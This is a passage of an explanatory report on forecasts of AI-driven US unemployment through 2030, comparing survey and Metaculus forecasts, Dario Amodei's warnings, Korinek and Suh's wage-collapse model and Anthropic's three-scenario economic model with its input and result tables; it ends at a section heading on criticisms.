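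The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. After pooling the economists' answers, Karger and colleagues found a 10 percent chance that participation would be below 56.9 percent in 2030. If AI progress was rapid, there was a 10 percent chance that it would be below 53.1 percent. These figures cover all causes, including aging and recessions. Either fall would mean more than 15 million people leaving the labor force, which is closer to the mass displacement that pessimists expect than to Goldman's forecast. The median answers, though, fit the view that unemployment will rise modestly.

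### What the Metaculus crowd expects

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and compete for accuracy rankings and prizes. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines users' predictions about jobs, including those of five professional forecasters whom the site pays to explain their reasoning. Between 35 and 42 people had answered each question in the next table by December 5, 2026. Each range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the crowd sees a one-in-four chance of a result below it and the same chance of a result above it.

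| Metaculus question, for 2030 | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Change in US employment since 2025 | −0.9% | −6.2% to +3.2% |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 2.8% | 1.5% to 4.9% |
| Unemployment rate among new graduates | 9.5% | 7.1% to 11.7% |

If the labor force stayed the same size, a 0.9 percent fall in employment would put unemployment at about 5 percent, the same as the economists' forecast. AI seems to account for much of the fall. On a separate question, where people assumed that AI stops improving on benchmarks, the median forecast was a 0.9 percent rise. The difference of 1.8 percentage points is about 3 million jobs. Fear of a recession explains less, since the median forecast was still a 0.4 percent fall when people assumed that the economy would grow.

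The crowd is much more worried than Goldman about bad outcomes. It sees a one in four chance that employment will fall by at least 6.2 percent. A 6.2 percent fall would mean about 10 million fewer jobs, and unemployment of around 10 percent if nobody left the labor force.

The forecast for long-term unemployment is also gloomier than the one for employment. The long-term unemployment rate, which usually counts people who have been looking for work for 27 weeks or longer, is now about 1.1 percent. A rise to 2.8 percent would put overall unemployment above 6 percent, even if the long-term unemployed made up 45 percent of all unemployed people, compared with 28 percent today. On this question, the crowd is closer to expecting a serious recession than a smooth move into other jobs.

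The crowd is this pessimistic even though its productivity forecast is close to Goldman's. The median Metaculus forecast is that output per hour will be 15.4 percent higher in 2030 than in 2025. If it would have grown by 1.5 percent a year without AI, AI adds about 7 percent in five years, almost exactly Goldman's pace. By Goldman's ratios, that would raise unemployment by about half a percentage point. The crowd must therefore think that AI will eliminate more jobs for a given productivity gain than past technology did, or that something else will go wrong.

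Metaculus questions with few forecasters deserve little weight. On *What will be the annual US unemployment rate in 2027?* (2022), the median forecast from just 14 people was 6.2 percent, while professional forecasters expect 4.3 percent. On *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025), 44 people gave a 33 percent chance that the rate would reach 20 percent for three months before 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the current forecast for new graduates, which gives only a 25 percent chance of a rate above 11.7 percent in 2030.

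### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating job losses?

Many forecasters have recently been wrong about AI itself, usually by expecting too little. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these in September 2026.

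Some forecasts were too slow, but *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

Most forecasters have been right so far about AI's effect on jobs. Todd, who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming, agreed with the majority that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. Most people moderately underestimated AI's use at work, expecting it to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7 percent. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption lags well behind what AI can do.

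The institute's survey can help estimate how much the error about AI matters. If forecasters were simply too cautious about AI, their forecasts for rapid progress can serve as the corrected ones. The economists' median for unemployment in 2030 then rises from 5 to 6 percent. Superforecasters, who underestimated AI the most, would have to revise their forecasts more. Their median for labor force participation falls from 62 to 59 percent, a difference of about 8 million people. These changes are substantial, but most of the extra harm would be people leaving the labor force, and the unemployment rate would stay far below 10 percent.

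This correction works only if forecasters are right about how very capable AI would affect the economy. Todd's scores mostly test beliefs about the speed of AI progress, but Karger and colleagues found that those beliefs explain much less of the experts' disagreement about the long run than beliefs about the economic effects of capable AI, which explain most of it.

Goldman could also be wrong about the size of the productivity gain, because it has kept its forecast at 15 percent since August 2025 while AI improved faster than most people expected. If the gain is 30 percent, the same ratios imply that AI would displace 18 percent of workers. Over ten years, with four-month job searches, that would still add only 0.6 percentage points to unemployment. If better AI also halved the time companies take to adopt it, the rise would be 1.2 points, or 3.6 points if job searches also lasted a year.

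The good record on jobs is not strong evidence for the years ahead, because the forecasts have hardly been tested. Someone who expects 10 percent unemployment in 2030 could also have expected very little change by the end of 2026.

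## The view that unemployment could pass ten percent

The best-known forecast of mass unemployment from AI comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025), Amodei warned that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. At 20 percent, about 34 million Americans would be looking for work, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026.

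### How the forecast has changed

Amodei said this "could" happen and gave no probability, so the claim falls somewhere between a forecast and a scenario. Unusually, he paired high unemployment with a boom, describing a world in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". By contrast, the investment research firm Citrini Research has published a scenario in which laid-off office workers cut their spending and markets crash. CNN reported the same 20 percent figure and time frame the day after the Axios interview appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI job disruption could lead to 20% unemployment in 5 years*.

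In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei restated the prediction that AI could "displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" within one to five years. That passage doesn't repeat the unemployment figure. Later in the essay, Amodei describes the jobs as "disrupted", which is weaker because a disrupted job may still exist. Amodei also agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. The essay doesn't make clear whether the five years still run from May 2025, ending in May 2030, or restart in January 2026.

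Amodei sounded more hopeful at a press briefing on May 5, 2026, though his emphasis had changed more than his opinion. He said that "if you automate 90% of the job, then everyone does the 10%", and that this 10 percent grows to fill the working day. He also said that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and could cause a "big disruption". *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treated the hopeful remarks as a change of story, but Amodei's January essay had already described the same process, using farm machinery as the example. He wrote there that he "would bet pretty strongly against" AI following that path.

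In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", which might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The essay's discussion of jobs gives no unemployment rate or date, so the claim is harder to test. It is also in one way more pessimistic than a forecast of a spike in unemployment, which could be temporary.

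Two other prominent warnings gave no figure. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years". Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, quote that remark and find that graduate unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, told Axios that AI would "eviscerate" office jobs for people under 30. The closest forecast with a probability comes from Metaculus users, who give a one-in-four chance that employment will fall enough to push unemployment to around 10 percent by 2030.

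### What ten percent would require

One objection to Amodei's forecast is that he published no calculation with it. Sixteen months later, the Anthropic Institute published scenarios for 2030, which *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) presents as three levels of disruption. The scenarios show which assumptions lead to which unemployment rates, but they don't show that a rate of 10 to 20 percent is likely.

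There is no standard count of entry-level white-collar jobs, but suppose they make up a fifth of the 100 million jobs in knowledge work. Losing half of them would eliminate 10 million jobs, equal to 5.9 percent of the labor force. If all of those workers kept looking for work but found none, unemployment would rise from 4 to about 10 percent. Losing half of entry-level jobs would raise unemployment to 20 percent only if they made up more than half of all knowledge work. The upper end of the forecast is therefore plausible only if many experienced workers lose their jobs too.

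Many of the 10 million would find other work, so the unemployment rate depends heavily on how long they search. Ten million job losses over three years come to about 280,000 a month, which would raise the separation rate from 0.92 to about 1.09 percent. The table uses the formula *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*) to find how long the average job search must last for unemployment to settle at each rate. The average search normally lasts a little over four months.

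| Unemployment rate | Average search, normal job losses | Average search, 280,000 extra job losses a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 months | 10 months |
| 15% | 19 months | 16 months |
| 20% | 27 months | 23 months |

The extra job losses make little difference to the unemployment rate. If people still found work at the normal pace, more than 2.5 million extra people would have to lose their jobs every month to keep unemployment at 10 percent. So anyone who expects 10 percent needs to explain why everyone looking for work, not just people displaced by AI, would take more than twice as long to find it as they do now.

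### The argument step by step

In his January essay, Amodei's explanation starts with the speed of AI progress. In about two years, he writes, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. A worker who spends two years retraining may find that AI can do the new job too. Unemployment could reach 10 percent by 2030 only if job losses are fast, because gradual losses give people time to find other work. Amodei accepts, however, that speed alone would make the transition painful but would not prevent the labor market from recovering.

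AI also affects many occupations at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one field would normally try another. If all three cut hiring together, that option disappears. This part of the argument matters most for unemployment because losing that option directly lengthens job searches. Amodei adds that AI tends to overtake less able workers first in every field, and that ability is harder to change than skills. He fears these workers could become an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'".

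When machines took over farm work, people moved into factory jobs that those machines couldn't do. Amodei expects AI, by contrast, to be good at many of the jobs that its spread creates, and notes that developers find each model's weaknesses and train the next one to fix them. A permanent fall in the demand for workers would require AI to take most new tasks, but a temporary rise to 10 percent unemployment would not. Unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009, when people could still do plenty of things that machines could not.

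Finally, competition makes companies adopt AI even if they would rather keep their staff. An insurer that keeps all its claims clerks has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Amodei expects start-ups either to help slow companies adopt AI or to take their customers. The job losses would come after 2030 if adoption were slow, however capable AI became. Amodei concedes that adoption will take years in some places, and he says this is why the forecast allows up to five years even though he expects the technology to be ready much sooner.

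Even if all four steps are right, high unemployment may not follow. People who lose office jobs could take worse-paid work, and if wages fell far enough, employers might hire nearly all of them. Unemployment would reach 10 percent only if wages fell slowly, or if these workers turned down the available jobs or couldn't do them. Amodei's phrase "unemployed or very-low-wage" leaves open whether he expects unemployment or low-paid work.

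### Korinek and Suh's model of a wage collapse

The economists Korinek and Suh analyze the low-wage outcome in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task a person can.

They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to do each one. Adding two numbers ranks very low, and walking over rough ground ranks high. An automation frontier separates the tasks that machines can do as well as people can from the more complex tasks that only people can do. This frontier advances steadily as computing improves.

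The tasks are complements, so doing more of one is of little use without the others. This helps workers at first, because machines are plentiful and the tasks that only people can do limit production, so employers pay well for that work. As machines become able to do more tasks, the existing machines must cover more of them and the same workers are left with fewer, until human work is no longer the bottleneck.

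Write Φ for the share of tasks below the frontier, *K* for the amount of capital and *L* for the amount of labor. Workers earn more than machines as long as

*K* / *L* > Φ / (1 − Φ).

This means that each task machines can do must have more capital than each remaining task has labor. Once that stops being true, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, and the wage falls to the return on a machine. With Korinek and Suh's starting values (*K* = 4.6, *L* = 1), this happens when Φ reaches 82 percent. The next table applies their wage formula to those values and assumes no new capital investment.

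| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 75% | 65% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 82% or more | 36% |

Output rises by 31 percent over the same range, while wages fall by almost two thirds. The starting share of 61 percent covers everything that machines of any kind already do. Korinek and Suh chose it so that workers initially receive 66 percent of income, and it isn't comparable with measures of exposure to AI.

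Investment works in the other direction, because more capital makes workers scarce again. The outcome therefore depends on a race between automation and investment. If there will always be some tasks too complex for machines, wages eventually collapse only when the share of tasks left to people shrinks faster each year than

(*A* − ρ − δ) / η,

where *A* is the productivity of capital, ρ is how impatient savers are, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. The paper's values give (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2, or 18 percent a year. If the share shrinks more slowly than that, wages keep growing. If no task is too complex for machines, wages collapse no matter how much people invest.

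Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- **Business as usual.** The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, and wages and output both grow.
- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise a little and then collapse before machines can do everything.
- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation.** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start growing again around year nine, once investment has caught up.

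The five- and 20-year figures come from a guess the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the model doesn't predict when a collapse would happen. The burst is the closest of the four to Amodei's forecast for the next few years. It also suggests that a collapse in demand for workers might last most of a decade and still be temporary.

All four cases assume that wages adjust at once and everybody works, so the model can't by itself support a forecast of 10 percent unemployment. Suppose a claims clerk who used to earn $50,000 can now get only $18,000, a fall of the size in the table. The clerk might take the job, spend a year looking for a better one, or stop looking for work. Only the year of searching would raise the unemployment rate. Korinek has since worked on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, which do include job searches, and in the extreme scenario unemployment passes 10 percent.

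### Anthropic's plan for very high unemployment

Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* alongside Amodei's June essay, with proposals for three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* puts the highest US rate of the 20th century at about 25 percent, in 1933. The framework doesn't estimate how likely each level is.

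If unemployment reached 10 percent, Anthropic mainly proposes extending unemployment insurance automatically and for longer. It would also support rules that slow how quickly companies displace workers, provided the rules apply to all companies, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to its rivals.

The highest level combines record unemployment with record output, much like the world Amodei described in 2025. Job searches last more than a year and then more than two, which is roughly what the formula requires for 20 percent unemployment. Benefits would have to replace the incomes of a large share of the workforce for years, and Anthropic suggests moving them toward a common minimum instead of tying them to past wages. Taxes on work would bring in a shrinking share of the economy's income as the need for support grew. Possible replacements include higher taxes on capital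 gains and a levy on AI use, which could fund a universal basic income. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this case.

Some of its proposals for milder disruption could do harm in this scenario. Tax credits for keeping staff make sense if the shock is temporary, but if demand for workers has fallen for good, they tie people's incomes more closely to jobs that are disappearing. Anthropic also warns that people may keep their jobs while pay and security get worse. A government that waited for 10 percent unemployment before acting would miss a wage collapse like the one in Korinek and Suh's model.

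### Does Amodei's position undermine the forecast?

Amodei sells the technology he is warning about. He gave the Axios interview after a day on stage promoting it, and his claim that AI can do half of entry-level office work also gives employers a good reason to buy it. But the warning also invites taxes and regulation. In the same interview, he suggested that perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models should go to the government, and said this was "not in my economic interest".

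Commercial interest could also explain Amodei's more hopeful tone in May 2026. Lichtenberg suggested that he had either changed his mind or found the old message too politically damaging. Since self-interest can explain both the warning and the softer version, it is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right, but it is a good reason to give Amodei's word less weight and the argument more. Amodei answered people who accuse AI companies of hype by asking, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a reason to prepare for high unemployment, but it isn't evidence that it will happen.

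A more serious challenge came from Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, who wrote in July 2026 that so far "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that McCrory had found unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory also didn't expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now".

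This contradicts Amodei less than the headline suggests, since he had agreed in January that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet. Comparing unemployment rates by occupation is also a poor way to detect a hiring freeze, because graduates looking for a first job have no previous occupation. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that AI may be slowing hiring. But Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to older graduates, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking.

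If AI has no noticeable effect before July 2027, as McCrory expects, unemployment would have to rise by about six percentage points in under three years to reach 10 percent by May 2030. A rise that fast is possible, since unemployment rose by five points in less than two years around the 2008 financial crisis, but it would take job losses on the scale of a severe recession.

The two disagree more deeply about the gaps in what AI can do. McCrory, who calls AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged," says there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and that complex work still needs people to direct it and catch mistakes. Amodei thinks developers fix nearly every such weakness quickly, often within months. If McCrory is right, most office workers will keep part of their job and may get more done. But that part will keep shrinking if Amodei is right, and displaced workers will find fewer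 office jobs to move into.

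## One model that produces all three outcomes

Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs and Amodei use such different methods that it is hard to tell which assumptions they disagree about. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues put the main assumptions into a single model. Unemployment at the start of 2030 is 3.9 percent with cautious inputs, 4.6 percent with moderate ones and 11.9 percent with extreme ones. Anyone can enter their own assumptions in Anthropic's online version, *What will our economic future look like?*

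The model compares each scenario with a path without AI, on which GDP grows by 2 percent a year and unemployment stays at 3.8 percent. Because the actual unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, the increases in unemployment of 0.1, 0.8 and 8.1 points are more informative than the levels.

### Two groups of workers and five inputs

The model splits workers into two groups. Knowledge workers hold 62.4 percent of jobs, and AI can do some of their tasks. Electricians, cooks, drivers and everyone else hold the other 37.6 percent, and AI affects them only indirectly.

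A task is a type of work, such as reviewing an insurance claim. AI may review some claims while clerks review the rest, so the model counts each review separately. Five inputs describe AI's role:

- ***m*, reach:** the share of the economy's work, weighted by pay, that consists of tasks AI can do or help with.
- ***d*, adoption:** the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- ***a*, gain:** how much cheaper AI makes each piece of work. It is a natural logarithm, so *a* = 0.45 means that the cost falls to *e*^−0.45, or 64 percent of what it was.
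- **ψ, automated share:** the share of AI's work that it does in place of a worker. In the rest, AI helps a worker who still does the job.
- **ρ, reinstatement:** the amount of new work for people that appears for each unit of work automated.

In mid-2026, *m* was 0.14 and *d* was 0.10, so AI did about 1.4 percent of the economy's work. The value of *m* comes from data on how people use Claude, and the value of *d* comes from Census Bureau surveys of businesses. Both then follow S-shaped curves to the values the scenario sets for 2030.

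AI raises total factor productivity by roughly 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*, where 0.6 is labor's share of income. This is Acemoglu's method with different inputs. The modest scenario's values give a gain of 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.7 percent by 2030. Acemoglu estimated almost the same gain, but over ten years.

### The substantial scenario by hand

In the substantial scenario, *m* reaches 0.30 and *d* reaches 0.40, so AI does 12 percent of the economy's work in 2030. It does three quarters of that in place of workers, which takes away 9 percent of the work people did before. One new task for people appears for every four that AI automates, which gives back 2.25 percent. Net displacement is

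0.75 × 0.75 × 12% = 6.75%.

AI helps workers do the remaining 3 percent of the economy's work faster, which lowers its cost, so customers buy more of it. Under the model's assumptions, this extra demand uses up half of the labor saved, so augmentation releases another 0.03 × 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.7 percent, bringing the total to 7.4 percent.

The one-half comes from σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is set at 0.5 in the model. A value below 1 means tasks are complements, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, calls the slow tasks "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He notes there that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they did in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

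Far fewer than 7.4 percent of workers have to change occupation, because both groups still have plenty of other work to do. The model spreads the released labor across the remaining tasks in proportion. Knowledge work takes back 62.4 percent of it and the other occupations take 37.6 percent. About 2.8 percent of all workers must therefore cross from one group to the other, which is 4.5 percent of knowledge workers. As a formula, the required fall in knowledge employment is approximately

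(37.6 / 62.4) × [(1 − ρ)ψ*md* + (1 − σ)(1 − ψ)*mda*].

The full simulation gives a fall of 3.9 percent, compared with 4.5 percent in the hand calculation, mainly because it starts later. The hand calculation starts in 2024, before the use of language models spread, and the simulation starts in mid-2026. By then, according to the same formula, AI would already have cut knowledge employment by about half a point. Two smaller differences nearly cancel out. The exact version of the formula gives 4.8 percent instead of 4.5, but in the simulation knowledge workers' pay also falls relative to other pay, so companies keep some people they would otherwise do without.

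In Anthropic's model, 2.5 percent of all workers, or about 4 million people, have been displaced from knowledge work by 2030. That 2.5 percent consists of 1.8 percent who have moved to other occupations and 0.7 percent who still need to move. Those who still need to move account for most of the 0.8-point rise in unemployment.

### Why some displaced workers stay unemployed

In the model, knowledge workers' pay falls toward the level at which companies would keep nearly all of them, closing half of the remaining gap each year. Until pay reaches that level, companies want fewer knowledge workers than are available.

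Companies first stop replacing people who leave, and lay workers off only if that isn't enough. In a normal month, 0.63 percent of knowledge workers leave or lose their jobs and become unemployed. The substantial scenario requires an average cut of only 0.09 percent a month, so companies could make nearly all of it without layoffs, and job seekers would see a hiring slowdown. The extreme scenario requires an average cut of almost 0.6 percent a month. Companies have to lay people off to reach that, because most of the cuts come after 2027, when scarce jobs also make people less willing to quit.

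Other occupations need more workers, but each month employers there post openings for only a tenth, a quarter or half of the gap, depending on the scenario. Employers post openings fastest in the extreme scenario, which makes it milder than it would otherwise be.

Unemployed knowledge workers look for jobs in both groups, but they are less likely to find one outside knowledge work. The model sets their search strength there at 17 percent of a normal job seeker's, which matches how often people switch groups now. The substantial scenario lowers this to 8 percent and the extreme scenario to 4 percent.

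In the model, an unemployed knowledge worker normally has about an 18 percent chance each month of finding another knowledge job and an almost 4 percent chance of finding a job in the other group. More openings in the other group raise the chance of crossing over only up to a point, because even a fully effective job seeker with unlimited openings finds work in a given month at most 76 percent of the time. A knowledge worker's monthly chance of crossing over therefore can't exceed 13 percent in the modest scenario, 6 percent in the substantial one or 3 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, a claims clerk who could find no office work would need almost three years on average to get a job elsewhere, even if openings there were unlimited.

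The 11.9 percent therefore depends a lot on the assumption about switching, which has little direct evidence behind it. Korinek and colleagues concede that nobody can estimate it precisely, because AI hasn't yet displaced a large share of workers. They expect switching to be harder than usual, since many people would be looking at the same time for jobs that don't exist yet.

### Inputs and results

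The first table gives the inputs for 2030. The cost savings are the values of *a* converted to percentages.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the economy's work AI does (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work (*a*) | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Automated share (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
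| Reinstatement (ρ) | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Search strength outside knowledge work | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of the job gap that other employers advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The results are for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are relative to the no-AI path.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
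| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Knowledge employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to the view that AI will barely raise unemployment. The substantial scenario corresponds to productivity forecasts that banks and consultancies, including Goldman Sachs, published in 2023. Its 0.8-point rise in unemployment is near Goldman's estimate of 0.6 points.

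The extreme scenario resembles Amodei's combination of a boom and mass unemployment. Nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). Even so, unemployment stays below 20 percent, the top of Amodei's range. But Gizmodo found that the most extreme settings in the online version produce nearly 30 percent unemployment.

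Workers outside knowledge work gain in every scenario because their work complements what AI does. For example, if AI speeds up building designs and permits, developers can start more projects and need more construction workers. In the extreme scenario, pay outside knowledge work is a third higher than it would be without AI, partly because so few knowledge workers manage to switch into these jobs. Wages for cooks and drivers seem unlikely to rise that much while one in eight people is looking for work, unless switching is as difficult as the scenario assumes.

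### How quickly wages adjust

Wage rigidity determines whether knowledge workers suffer mainly through unemployment or lower pay. The model represents it with the parameter ξ. Actual pay can differ from the pay at which everyone would have work, and ξ is the share of that gap that remains after a year. The next table shows the extreme scenario with different values of ξ and everything else unchanged.

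| Time for pay to close half the gap | Knowledge workers' wage | Unemployment, knowledge workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ξ = 0) | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 year (ξ = 0.5, the main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 2.4 years (ξ = 0.75) | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 7 years (ξ = 0.9) | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

With fully flexible pay, unemployment is lower than it would have been without AI, and knowledge employment falls by just 1.3 percent. But knowledge workers earn 42 percent less, similar to the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's earlier model.

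Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, which suggests that ξ is near 0.9, but pay for new hires adjusts much faster, which suggests a lower value. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because they expect a large, obvious and permanent shock to weaken the usual resistance to pay cuts, which became common in 2009 and 2020. Their guess is reasonable, but it could easily be wrong by enough to move the extreme result by two or three points.

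The choice of ξ matters much less in the substantial scenario, where displacement is moderate. Making wages stickier by raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases unemployment from 4.6 percent to 5.2 percent, still well below 10 percent.

### The supply of capital

Companies need chips, data centers and software to automate work. If investors can supply these at the usual cost, competition passes AI's savings on to workers through higher real wages. If this capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and keep more of the gain. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. Five years of saving at past rates would not provide that much, but companies can build data centers within a year or two and borrow worldwide to fund them.

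| Response of capital to a 1 percent higher price | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labor share, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (the main case) | +2.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The supply of capital can determine whether the average worker gains or loses, but it isn't in the formula for the required fall in knowledge employment. Expecting plentiful data centers is therefore a good reason to be hopeful about wages, but not to expect fewer displaced office workers.

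In the main version of the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they get a smaller share of a larger economy. Capital income is 81 percent higher. Keeping knowledge workers' total income at its no-AI level would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, a scale that Korinek and colleagues call unprecedented as a response to new technology.

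Tabarrok (2026) considers this too pessimistic in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, during a contraction, and in this scenario the government would have a much bigger economy to tax. This argument depends on that growth. One milder combination takes reach, adoption and productivity gains from the substantial scenario, takes the automated share, reinstatement and search difficulty from the extreme scenario, and assumes scarce capital. GDP is then only 7.2 percent higher, and protecting knowledge workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain.

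### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, asking when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it saves, how often it works alone and how long displaced workers would take to find a job in a new occupation. They converted the answers into model inputs and ran the model for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030.

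| Input | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (*m*) | 44% | 20% to 59% |
| Adoption (*d*) | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Gain (*a*) | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 |
| Automated share (ψ) | 47% | 25% to 65% |
| Search strength outside knowledge work | 6.4% | 2.5% to 11.1% |

The median result is 4.6 percent unemployment and GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, which is very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the unemployment results falls between about 4 and 6 percent. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

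The model calculated these unemployment rates from the survey answers; the survey didn't ask people to forecast unemployment. For everything the survey left out, including reinstatement and wage rigidity, the model used the substantial scenario's values, which pulls the results toward that scenario. The question about time savings was about today's AI, but the researchers used the answers for 2030. About 30 percent of people thought AI saves no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent thought it at least halves the time.

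The answers on reach depend heavily on the wording. When the researchers asked knowledge workers about their own jobs, the median answer was that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that takes up 27 percent of their hours, while the eight-task list implies 71 percent of knowledge work. Using the lower number would make *m* about 0.17, lower than in even the modest scenario. Workers may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know about parts of the work that the list leaves out.

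### What the model leaves out

For a forecast of high unemployment, the model's biggest omission is the effect of lost income on spending. A laid-off claims clerk eats out less, so a restaurant needs fewer cooks. In the model, the cook's wage rises instead. The model calculates how much the economy can produce, but not whether anyone can afford to buy it, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) describes another version of the problem, in which automation shrinks the consumer market from which AI developers hope to earn their returns. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) makes the broader criticism that few economic studies of AI examine what people will want the extra output for.

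The model leaves out weak spending, which could push unemployment above 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario, but it also leaves out the demand created by building data centers. It has no recessions, financial crises or government responses either. If AI investment collapsed, unemployment could rise even if AI had displaced few workers.

Other simplifications are likely to make the model's unemployment rate too high. Everyone in the model stays in the labor force, but the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected participation to fall sharply if AI progressed rapidly. Young people in the model also can't choose different careers in response to AI, because new workers join the two groups in proportion to their current size. Tabarrok points out that a retiring accountant doesn't need to retrain as a nurse if a young person studies nursing instead of accounting, though he concedes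 that this would make little difference by 2030.

The model assumes that workers within each group are identical, so a claims clerk who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage on the first day. This leaves out much of the cost of changing occupation. The groups are also crude. Anthropic gives nursing as an example of a job displaced programmers might move into, but the model counts nurses as knowledge workers. In reality, some knowledge occupations could grow quickly while others shrink, and displaced people could find work without leaving the group.

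The model includes no advances in robotics, either. If robots also took over warehouse and construction work, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into. This is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030.

### Criticisms from reviewers and economists

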